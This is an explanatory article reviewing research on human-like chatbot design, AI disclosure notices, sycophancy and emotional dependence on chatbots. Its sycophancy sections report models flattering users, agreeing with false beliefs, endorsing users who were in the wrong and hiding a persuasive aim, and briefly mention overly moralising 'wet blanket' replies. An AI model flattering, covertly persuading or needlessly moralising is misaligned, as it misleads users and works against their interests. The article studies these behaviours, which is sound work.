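Ratings of human-likeness averaged 3.98 out of 5 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Overall, 76% of people said they would prefer a more human-like system.

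The second experiment tested four versions of a chatbot, with 400 people in each of six countries. Some people saw a human emoji and a name such as Alex, and got informal messages of varying length and speed. Others saw a robot emoji and got neutral, evenly timed replies. In each group, the chatbot was either warm and curious about the user or factual and focused on the task.

The version with both sets of human-like features scored 0.39 points higher for human-likeness, on a 5-point scale, than the version with neither. Each set on its own added about 0.2 points. The features did not change how intelligent, competent or conscious the chatbot seemed to people.

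People also engaged more with the most human-like version (d = 0.25). Its average user was more engaged than about 60% of the people who had the least human-like one. It is unclear what increased, because the paper refers to the number of messages in one place and their length in another. The human-like chatbot also wrote more, which may have led people to write more.

To measure trust, the researchers gave each person 100 points, worth real money, and let them send any number to the chatbot. The points they sent tripled, and the chatbot decided how many to return. Someone who sent 40 points would finish with 120 if the chatbot returned half of the tripled points, and with 60 if it returned none. People sent almost exactly the same amount to the most and least human-like versions (d = 0.002), and the data rule out all but a small difference. They also did not report significantly more trust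 in the most human-like version.

This result counts against the view that people always trust a human-like chatbot more. It also fits Kadambi and colleagues' finding that trust depends mostly on competence, which the design did not affect. But the game is a poor test of whether people would follow a chatbot's advice. The researchers had told participants that the AI's goal was to maximise its own points, so sending it points meant betting that it would act against that goal. Someone could decline to send points and still believe what the chatbot told them about unemployment benefit.

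The effects differed between countries. In Brazil, human-like design made people more willing to use the chatbot again, to see it as a friend and to say they trusted it. In Japan, the version with a human name and informal style but no added warmth had the opposite effects. These differences are less certain than the overall results. The researchers compared three versions with the least human-like one on six outcomes in six countries, for a total of 108 comparisons. If design had no effect, about five of these would still look significant by chance. Each version also had only about 100 users per country, too few to detect small effects.

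Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that the risk of human-like design depends on how it combines with culture and is not inherent in the design. Their evidence supports this only for brief, harmless conversations, because a few minutes' chat about food gives people little reason to depend on the chatbot or reveal anything private. The study used a 2024 model and typed conversations, so a current model with a realistic voice might have stronger effects. Three of the four researchers work for Google, which sells such products, and the fourth worked there during the study.

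### Memory and repeated conversations

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a longer study from Google DeepMind, separates the effect of giving a chatbot personal information about the user from the effect of talking to one repeatedly. In the study, 992 people talked with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot. One received summaries of the earlier conversations, another received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and the third had no personal information.

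People felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, but personalisation made no detectable difference. Average closeness was 4.18 with memory, 4.22 with the questionnaire profile and 4.16 with neither. People also reported deeper and more intimate conversations over time, at about the same rate in every group. Personalisation did not lead them to accept more of the chatbot's impossible suggestions in a final task, or to feel more regret about what they had shared.

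The researchers attribute the growing closeness mainly to repeated exposure. This is probably right, but the study gives weaker evidence for it than for its finding that personalisation had no effect. Everyone had five conversations, so the study had no comparison group without them. The topic also changed each day, and some topics may have led to more intimacy than others.

In the transcripts, the number of pieces of personal information people revealed rose by about 0.16 a day without personalisation and 0.25 a day with memory. People may tell a chatbot with memory more about themselves without feeling that the conversation has become more intimate. That would matter for privacy, because users can't easily hold back if they don't notice how much they are sharing. However, the researchers had not planned this analysis as a main test, and the groups' overall averages (3.34 against 3.04) did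 not differ significantly after a correction for multiple comparisons.

By the end of the study, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. Participants whose chatbot had memory or no personalisation had also become less comfortable asking people, but those whose chatbot used a questionnaire profile had not. The researchers suggest that a chatbot with a profile feels more like a machine, while one with memory feels more like a friend. This wouldn't explain why the chatbot with no personalisation had the same effect as the one with memory.

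Five days is also short compared with months of use, and these chatbots had no instructions to form a bond. Models that researchers steered to seek a relationship produced growing signs of attachment over four weeks.

### What users gain

Human-like design also has benefits. Everyday language makes a chatbot easy to use, and speech lets people use one when they can't look at a screen or type.

Human-like design can also comfort users. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* cites research in which people benefited from talking about their feelings for 25 minutes, whether they believed they were talking to an AI or a person. That could be valuable to someone awake at three in the morning with nobody to ring. People may also tell a chatbot things they would be ashamed to tell a friend.

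Users react differently to a chatbot's warmth. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, people used a chatbot to rethink stressful situations. One said, "The whole mimicking empathy is annoying," while another found its message "kind" even though they knew it was automated. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* notes that most earlier studies assigned people to an AI or a human, so high ratings for an AI's replies did not show that people would seek it out.

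Developers might do best to keep plain conversational language and let users choose how warm the chatbot is. Claims of feelings or a personal history are harder to justify, because they are false or at least unsupported, and a chatbot can be clear and considerate without them. Training a model to be warmer can also make it less accurate.

### Does it help to tell people they are talking to a machine?

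An obvious safeguard is to tell users that a chatbot is an AI, which European Union law has required since August 2026 and some American states also require. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested such a notice on 1,500 British adults. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, which argued for a policy and was instructed to use facts and hide its aim of persuading them, but the notices differed.

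| What people saw | Average rise in support for the policy (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| A prominent label saying it was AI | 13.1 points |
| The label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label had no meaningful effect on persuasion or on how warmly people felt towards the chatbot. Nearly everyone in the labelled group remembered the label, so they hadn't overlooked it. It probably made little difference because people already knew they were talking to an AI, as 98–99% did in every group.

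Disclosing the chatbot's aim and instructions cut the effect by about half. It also made people rate the conversation as more manipulative and argue back more in their minds. They may not have judged the policy any better, though, because they may have resisted sound arguments along with weak ones. Participants also had to exchange at least two messages with the chatbot, whereas in real life some would have left after reading the notice. The notice's effect might also fade with repetition.

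Labeling who wrote a message can change how people respond to it when they don't already know. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes a study in which people read replies from an AI or a person. They felt less heard when they believed an AI had written the reply. When the labels were accurate, AI and human replies made people feel equally heard, because the AI's replies were better and this offset the effect of the label.

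Many of the people whom repeated reminders are meant to protect already know that their companion is a program. In an opinion paper described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that such reminders may fail or even do harm. People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip. A reminder could therefore encourage them to confide more, which tends to increase closeness. It could also make an isolated person feel more alone. Studies of people who formed strong attachments to chatbots they knew were not human support the claim that reminders may fail. The predicted harms are more speculative, and the researchers call for studies of when reminders help and when they should be paused.

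Disclosure is most useful to people who can't tell whether they are talking to an AI, such as someone who answers a phone call from a realistic synthetic voice. They can ask, but the answer may depend on the product. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) tested whether models identify themselves as AI when a user asks directly, and found that how often they did so varied substantially between providers and between media.

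## Why do chatbots flatter users, and what does flattery do?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. A sycophantic chatbot might accept a wrong date or approve of a user's unkind treatment of a friend. People can enjoy being told they are right even when they know they are talking to an AI. Preference training, which uses people's choices between responses, can make a model sycophantic even if its developers don't intend it.

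### How training can produce flattery

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace the problem to the people who rate replies in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the classic form of preference training. When a user believes something false, raters sometimes prefer the reply that agrees, perhaps because it seems kinder or because they share the mistake. The reward model then learns to score agreement more highly, and training the chatbot towards high scores makes it agree more often.

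Suppose raters prefer the agreeing reply in 60% of comparisons. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, which the reward model represents as a lead of about 0.41 points. Before preference training, the chatbot agrees with 20% of users who are wrong in this way, which is odds of 0.25. In an idealised version of the training:

**Odds of agreeing after training** = odds before training × 1.5^pressure

"Pressure" is how strongly the training favours high scores over staying close to the original model.

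| Pressure | Mistaken users the chatbot agrees with |
|---|---|
| 0 (no preference training) | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

A mild preference among raters can therefore make the chatbot almost certain to agree with the user's mistake. If raters preferred the correction by the same margin, a pressure of 5 would instead reduce agreement from 20% to about 3%. A model that is confident of the facts and almost never agrees with the mistake has little agreement to amplify, so flattery should grow most where the model is uncertain.

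Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions on which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer, and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies got a higher average score. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger selection increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the rest. The overall effect of preference training therefore depends on the reward model and the questions, which may be why Anthropic's preference model hardly changed the share of disempowering replies in the Claude.ai study.

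In theory, the developer can correct the raters' bias by subtracting a penalty from the score of any reply that agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.41 would cancel the bias. But this requires software that can reliably detect such agreement, including when a reply only implies it.

Shapira and colleagues also suspect, though they haven't tested it, that the bias is strongest when people rate replies to their own messages. Chatbot users do this when they press the thumbs-up button.

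### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their anger and rash decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday, 27 April, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

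OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including new ways to use memory and fresher data, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

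The tests before release didn't catch the problem. The update did well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it released the update because the trial users liked it. OpenAI's written rules for the model already prohibited flattery, as the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025).

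OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small changes.

This is OpenAI's own early assessment. The company published no experiment that removed only the new reward, so the case can't show how much the thumbs-up ratings contributed to the model's sycophancy. The case is better evidence about testing, because OpenAI decided to release the update based on users' approval, which a sycophantic model would be expected to produce.

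### Who was in the wrong?

Personal disputes rarely have a known correct answer, so *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with people. The models included GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini.

People responding to general requests for advice endorsed what the user had done or planned to do in 39% of cases. The paper reports that the models' rate was 48% higher. Lee (2026) argues in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* that such figures are gaps in percentage points, which would put the models' average at about 87%. However, the rate counts only replies that explicitly took a side. A typical model did this for 885 of 3,027 questions, so only about a quarter of all its replies were explicit endorsements.

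The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged the writers of these posts to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. The endorsement was often indirect. In an example from Stanford University (2026), a user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model replied, "Your actions, while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

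Cheng and colleagues then tested how such replies affect people in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. Participants in the first two imagined themselves in a conflict and read one reply. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat. The chatbot either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. The table shows how much flattering replies, compared with disapproving ones, changed average ratings on a 7-point scale.

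| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In their own messages to the other person, half of those who had received flattery apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism. In the live chat, people rated the flattering chatbot higher for quality and trust, and their stated willingness to use it again was 13% higher.

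How far a reply swayed people's judgement of the conflict depended on whether it took their side, not on whether its tone was warm or whether they believed a person had written it. Some participants called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair". People who mistake flattery for an outside opinion may end up worse off than people who never asked for one.

The experiments had no neutral version because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore don't show how much the flattery made people stubborn and how much the criticism made them sorry. The researchers measured intentions straight after one conversation. They also couldn't check who was at fault in the live chats, and someone whose partner bullies them, for example, might be right to feel less inclined to apologise.

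### Three weeks of flattery

Some of the same researchers later tested a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), which reports five studies with 3,075 people. The chatbot offered several perspectives without taking a side, and a second pass through the model removed any leftover validation.

In another study, of 1,099 people, one conversation with the flattering chatbot didn't make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot. The questions weren't the same as in the earlier experiments, but the result suggests that criticism accounted for part of the difference in those experiments.

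In the three-week main trial, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, mostly questionable choices such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The table compares the flattering chatbot with the neutral one. The effect size d is the difference between the groups divided by the spread of individual scores.

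| Outcome | Result with the flattering chatbot | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for asking friends and family over the chatbot | 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale | 0.19 |
| Satisfaction with real-life social contact | 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 | 0.20 |
| Time spent with other people | No detectable difference | −0.03 |
| Feeling understood by other people | No detectable difference | −0.08 |

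These effects are small. With a d of 0.20, the average person in the flattering group was less satisfied than about 58% of the neutral group. The researchers had registered satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so this result needs to be replicated. People felt almost as well understood by the flattering chatbot as by the people in their lives, and the researchers think this comparison made time with other people seem less satisfying. A statistical analysis of the same trial supports this explanation but can't prove it.

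The "more effortful" in the title comes from a separate study of 592 people, who had one conversation with a chatbot and then imagined discussing the same problem with someone close to them. Those who used the flattering chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to be understood (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). The study did not measure whether those later conversations took place or how they went.

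When 500 people tried all three chatbot styles without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, mostly because it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. This casts doubt on the idea that competition will remove flattery. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a validating chatbot, a challenging one or a popular model with its usual settings. People liked the validating chatbot more but felt they learned more from the challenging one. The popular model had much the same effects as the validating one.

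Ibrahim and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024 throughout, and told it how to behave. Their results therefore show what flattery can do, but not how much people get from current products.

### Warmer models made more mistakes

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether developers can make a chatbot friendlier without changing its answers. They had a language model rewrite 3,667 replies from real conversations in a warmer style, then trained each of five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. Their rewriting instructions, which appear in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), were to validate users' feelings without changing the facts.

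The models still became less accurate. On questions about general knowledge, medicine, common myths and conspiracy theories, their error rate rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad, and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In one example, a user who felt down suggested that the Earth was flat, and the warm model offered sympathy and agreed. (The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages.)

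To check whether any retraining would cause more mistakes, the researchers trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies. Those models made about as many mistakes as before, or fewer. Except for the smallest, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on such tests could miss the extra mistakes. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had smaller and less consistent effects.

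People often soften the truth to be kind, and a model that learns a warm style from their writing probably picks up this habit too. This doesn't make the trade-off between warmth and honesty inevitable. The models studied are now old, and large companies use more elaborate training. The researchers suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, but no one yet knows whether this would preserve both qualities.

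### Are newer models less sycophantic?

Companies report large reductions in sycophancy. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower for sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1 on the company's own test, according to a fact-checking note, *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026). Mashable's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) relays the company's finding that Opus 4.7 was less sycophantic than its predecessors and competitors.

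In June 2026, Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" on sycophancy compared with Sonnet 4.6. It also found slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which discourage, dismiss or moralise too much. A developer that measured only sycophancy could mistake such replies for progress.

These scores come from the company that sells the models. A relative fall also doesn't show how often a model still sides with someone who is in the wrong. The 51% that Cheng and colleagues found is now out of date, but the newer figures can't replace it because they come from different tests.

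### Support without flattery

Someone who has just lost a parent or finally left a violent partner may need encouragement far more than an assessment of their conduct. Agreement isn't sycophantic when the user is right. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, their reply to a letter about the study, Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that how much agreement is appropriate also depends on what the chatbot is for. People expect different things of an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider.

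Tact affects the wording and timing of an unwelcome point, while sycophancy changes the point or leaves it out because the user wouldn't like it. A flattering reply to the woman whose partner cancelled their weekend would agree that her partner has shown a pattern of disrespect, whereas a tactful reply could recognise that she is hurt and add that two cancellations don't show such a pattern.

She could test the chatbot by describing the same events from her partner's side. If it then tells him he is in the right, at least one of the two verdicts was probably flattery. This test won't expose flattery by omission. If the warehouse supervisor in Germany only wants sympathy after a bad shift, the chatbot can wait to tell him about the twelve-week delay in benefits, but it has to tell him before he resigns.

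## Do people become emotionally dependent on chatbots?

A warehouse supervisor might be emotionally dependent on a chatbot if he went back to it for sympathy every night and stopped ringing his brother, but not if he only wanted sympathy after one bad shift. Researchers disagree about whether such dependence amounts to addiction, how to measure it and how common it is.

### Attachment, addiction or habit

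In psychology, attachment usually means a bond in which a person seeks someone out for comfort and suffers when separated from them. A person with a behavioural addiction, such as gambling disorder, can't control an activity and continues it despite serious harm. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a recent review of 12 studies on robots and chatbots. The review concluded that people form meaningful bonds with them, with a wide range of involvement, but that the studies do not demonstrate true attachment or a distinct addiction. Twelve studies are too few to rule out addiction, and people can be dependent enough to suffer without meeting a clinical standard.

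Many scales for dependence on AI borrow their questions from research on addiction. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) gave several of these scales to 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used a chatbot at least weekly. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent on chatbots, but this group's average score was still on the "disagree" side of every dependence scale. Their median answer to a statement that they could not bear to lose access was 1 out of 5, the same as everyone else's.

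The scales may miss something, but the participants also seem to have meant something different by "dependent". They described turning to a chatbot first for almost everything, saving time, and letting it take over their learning and decisions. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship. Most were probably describing a habit of offloading work, which a scale for emotional dependence should not detect, though some described emotional needs, such as having to talk to a chatbot to calm down. Those who called themselves dependent used chatbots several times a day, and the others several times a week, but their sessions were not significantly longer. A warning that appears only after a long session could therefore miss many of them.

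Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, looked for dependence in conversations instead of questionnaires. They argue that reliance becomes a problem when it is compulsive, excludes other people or reduces the user's autonomy, not when emotional support exceeds a particular amount. They listed 14 behaviours that might indicate problematic reliance and, separately, 35 kinds of harm, so that they could check how often the two occurred together. Annotators then read 114 conversations that adults had donated from Replika and Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters.

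At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, and harm linked to the chatbot appeared in 10.5%. The first figure overstates the problem, because the most widespread behaviours, treating the chatbot as a real companion and telling it about one's private life, are neither compulsive nor exclusive. In five conversations users claimed that only the chatbot could meet their needs, in five they said they had no need to talk to other people, and in one the user showed a compulsion to return. Five of the conversations contained 61% of the messages that the annotators flagged, so intense reliance was concentrated in a few people. Compulsion is also hard to detect in transcripts, because users seldom mention trying and failing to stay away.

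### How many people are affected

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million or so weekly users, about 1.2 million people, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. OpenAI based the estimate on how many users' conversations matched a description of worrying use, which it had written with help from mental-health professionals. The description included, for example, exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations.

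The estimate could be far off in either direction. If the method wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, false alarms would make up two-thirds of the users it flagged. It would also miss anyone whose dependence didn't show in their messages. Outsiders can't check the figure.

Looser definitions of dependence give much higher numbers. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults in which 33% said they had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support at least once in the previous 12 months, and 4% said they did so daily. Most used general-purpose chatbots, and 5% used a product designed for companionship. These figures measure use of chatbots for support and are weak evidence of whether people could stop.

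### The OpenAI and MIT trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to talk to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers, from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), analysed results from 981 adults.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice. They also randomly assigned the type of conversation. Some people got a personal question each day, such as what they were most grateful for, some got an impersonal one, such as how historical events had shaped technology, and others chose their own topics. At the end, participants rated their loneliness from 1 to 4 and their emotional dependence from 1 to 5. The dependence scale covered distress at being separated from the chatbot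 and a sense of needing it.

Each number in the table is a regression coefficient, an estimate of how much a score changes when one factor changes and the others in the analysis stay the same. A positive number means more loneliness or dependence.

| Comparison | Assigned at random? | Loneliness | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | Yes | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Expressive voice instead of text | Yes | −0.03 | −0.11 |
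| Personal topics instead of free choice | Yes | +0.03 | −0.06 |
| More time per day with the chatbot | No | +0.03 | +0.10 |

The effects of voice and topic were small, and most went against the common fear that a more human-like chatbot makes people more dependent. But these estimates hold daily use constant, and the voice changed daily use. People with the expressive voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. If longer use increases dependence, the estimates leave out the harm the voice could do by making people talk longer. The advantages of voice also shrank or disappeared with longer daily use.

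The last row shows a correlation, because people decided for themselves how long to talk. Those who talked longer ended up lonelier and more dependent, and spent less time with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. Long conversations might have caused this, but people whose month was going badly might also have talked more, or a break-up might have led to both the longer conversations and the worse outcomes. The average use was 5.3 minutes a day and the highest was 28, so the trial provides almost no evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

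Across the whole group, loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did time spent with other people. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the results don't show whether chatbot use caused either change. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the holidays or the season might explain both.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) analyse the same trial in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences*. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues, and whether they would choose to talk to a person. The share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share choosing a person fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

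The change depended on what people had talked about. The share choosing AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among those given personal topics and by 9.5 points among those who chose their own, but fell by 1.2 points among those given impersonal topics. Because the researchers assigned the topics at random, this is better evidence of cause and effect than the overall rise. But before the first conversation, 31.6% of the personal group would already have chosen AI, compared with 20.2% of the impersonal group, a bigger gap than random assignment would normally leave. Shi and colleagues adjusted for this gap statistically.

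The gap may have come from people leaving the study. The analysis included 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, partly because the researchers excluded those who missed too many daily conversations or surveys. People who found the daily chats tedious were probably more likely to drop out, so the results apply best to those willing to continue.

### Liking and wanting

People can want something more while enjoying it less. A gambler may feel a stronger pull towards slot machines each month even though the games have become dull. Psychologists call the pleasure "liking" and the pull "wanting", and regard a growing gap between them as a possible sign of dependence. Kirk and colleagues tested whether a chatbot designed to build a relationship with its users produces such a gap.

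They defined relationship-seeking as a mixture of human-like cues, such as humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience, and actions that build a bond, such as gradually revealing more about itself. To control how much of this a chatbot did, they changed the model's internal activity instead of its instructions. While a language model processes text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a steering vector, another list of numbers, which shifts these representations towards relationship-seeking replies:

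**Adjusted activity** = original activity + λ × steering vector

With λ at 0, the model behaves normally. Raising λ above 0 makes it increasingly warm and personal, and lowering it below 0 makes it increasingly cold and formal. Users can't talk the model out of this setting, as they sometimes can with written instructions. Kirk and colleagues used five settings from −1 to +1 on Llama-3.1-70B, which anyone can download but is much less capable than today's leading systems.

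In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of the five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to emotional or political topics, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier chats. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| What people reported | Average difference | Change over the four weeks |
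|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | The lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with relationship-seeking |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with relationship-seeking |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only at the start and end |

Liking therefore faded while signs of wanting grew. The best evidence for wanting is the sadness people felt when conversations ended, but most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. They may also have been sorry that a paid study with a pleasant routine was ending. At the end, 44% chose to spend time saying goodbye to the chatbot. On average, people were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to the relationship-seeking versions than to the others, partly because many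 also said goodbye to the coldest one.

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked when the model's relationship-seeking was set to a moderate 0.5, and the most effusive version put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 behaved like their model at a setting of about 0.3, which is closer to that peak than to neutral.

They also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell, and found that 23% came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. This doesn't estimate how many were dependent, because everyone was placed in one of four groups and about a quarter would have landed in this one if the trends had been random. The difference between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed this pattern.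 With emotional topics as well, it was about one more for every 11.

The relationship-seeking versions gave people a slightly bigger lift in mood right after a conversation, but after a month they had made no detectable difference to depression, anxiety, loneliness or general well-being. People who discussed emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (by 0.06 standard deviations). A comparison with people who had talked to the chatbot only once suggests that the political conversations helped and the emotional ones had no effect. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so this explanation is tentative.

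### A year with Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and followed up 439 of them about a year later, by which time 108 had stopped using chatbots. Those who had used Character.AI more intensively at the start tended to use it more intensively a year later, confide in it more and use it more for companionship. People who were still heavily engaged had lower well-being, which the researchers' statistical model linked mainly to spending less time with other people in person.

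This fits the idea that companion chatbots displace people, but the survey can't establish the order of events because the researchers measured time with other people only at the follow-up, alongside well-being and current chatbot use. Someone might have turned to Character.AI because their friends had moved away. How much people used the service at the start had no significant direct link to their well-being a year later. The indirect links through time with other people were very weak, at about 0.02 standard deviations of well-being for each standard deviation of engagement.

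The study lost 63% of its participants, mostly because nearly 60% of the original group had left Prolific, the website through which the researchers had recruited them. About 92% of the rest took part again. Heavier users were less likely to return, as were people with higher well-being. Zhang and colleagues applied a standard correction for these losses, but it can't account for reasons for dropping out that they did not measure.

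Loneliness probably also leads people to use companion chatbots. In *Do AI companions make loneliness worse?*, an article on an app maker's website, Moen (2026) summarises another 12-month study, this one of more than 2,000 adults. More use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness later, and more loneliness predicted more use. If each increases the other, a study that measures both only once will make chatbots look more harmful than they are.

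### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked the common services, and the researchers checked ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

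Work and other practical tasks were the most frequent use of AI for 84% of the participants, and only about 3% of their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Nevertheless, over the two weeks, the loneliness of those who gave up AI fell by 0.10 standard deviations compared with the one-day group. With an effect of this size, the average person who gave up AI would be less lonely than about 54% of the one-day group. Those who gave up AI also reported meeting more people in person and having more support. Their emotional state, broader well-being and time spent working did not change significantly.

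Zhao and colleagues think that using AI for practical tasks replaces small contacts with other people. People rarely ask a colleague for ideas or a parent for a recipe to maintain the relationship, but asking helps to maintain it. In 7.7% of written comments, people who had given up AI mentioned asking someone a question they would otherwise have asked a chatbot. In 42%, they reported little or no change in their social lives.

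The participants were volunteers who had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week. People who can't face two weeks without a chatbot would have stayed away, and they presumably include the most dependent users. The two-week group earned $80 for complying and the one-day group earned $5.71, which may be why more of the two-week group finished the study (86% against 74%). An analysis that corrected for the uneven dropout gave similar results.

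Participants also knew whether they were using AI. Someone who has read that technology isolates people may expect to feel less lonely without it and answer accordingly, or make a point of seeing friends during the experiment. The researchers included the one-day group to reduce this problem, but one day and two weeks create different expectations. People did not report feeling better in general, which is some evidence that they weren't just trying to give the desired answer. But the effect is so small that even a slight bias in the answers could account for much of it.

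In a survey two weeks after the experiment, the group that had given up AI for longer was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations, and felt more competent and autonomous. They also reported using AI less. But usage records from those who shared them showed no significant difference, and only 442 of the 625 participants answered the survey, so the lasting effect is less certain than the effect during the experiment.

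The experiment did not measure emotional dependence. If its result is right, using a chatbot can somewhat reduce a person's contact with other people even if they aren't fond of the chatbot.

### When a companion changes or disappears

A chatbot can change or disappear overnight when its developer updates the model or closes the service. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users described it as the loss of a relationship and reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping, according to research that Nguyen and colleagues cite. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports a study in which some users also grieved when an update changed their companion's personality. General-purpose chatbots can provoke similar reactions. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, and so many users complained that the company restored the older model for paying customers within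 days.

Distress when a chatbot is unavailable is one sign of emotional dependence, but grief over a permanent loss is weaker evidence of it. People also grieve when a favourite club closes, and few would say they had been dependent on it. A user who can't sleep or work shows a stronger sign of dependence than one who is sad for a week and then rings a friend. Complaints about a new model can also have practical causes, such as worse answers or a broken routine.

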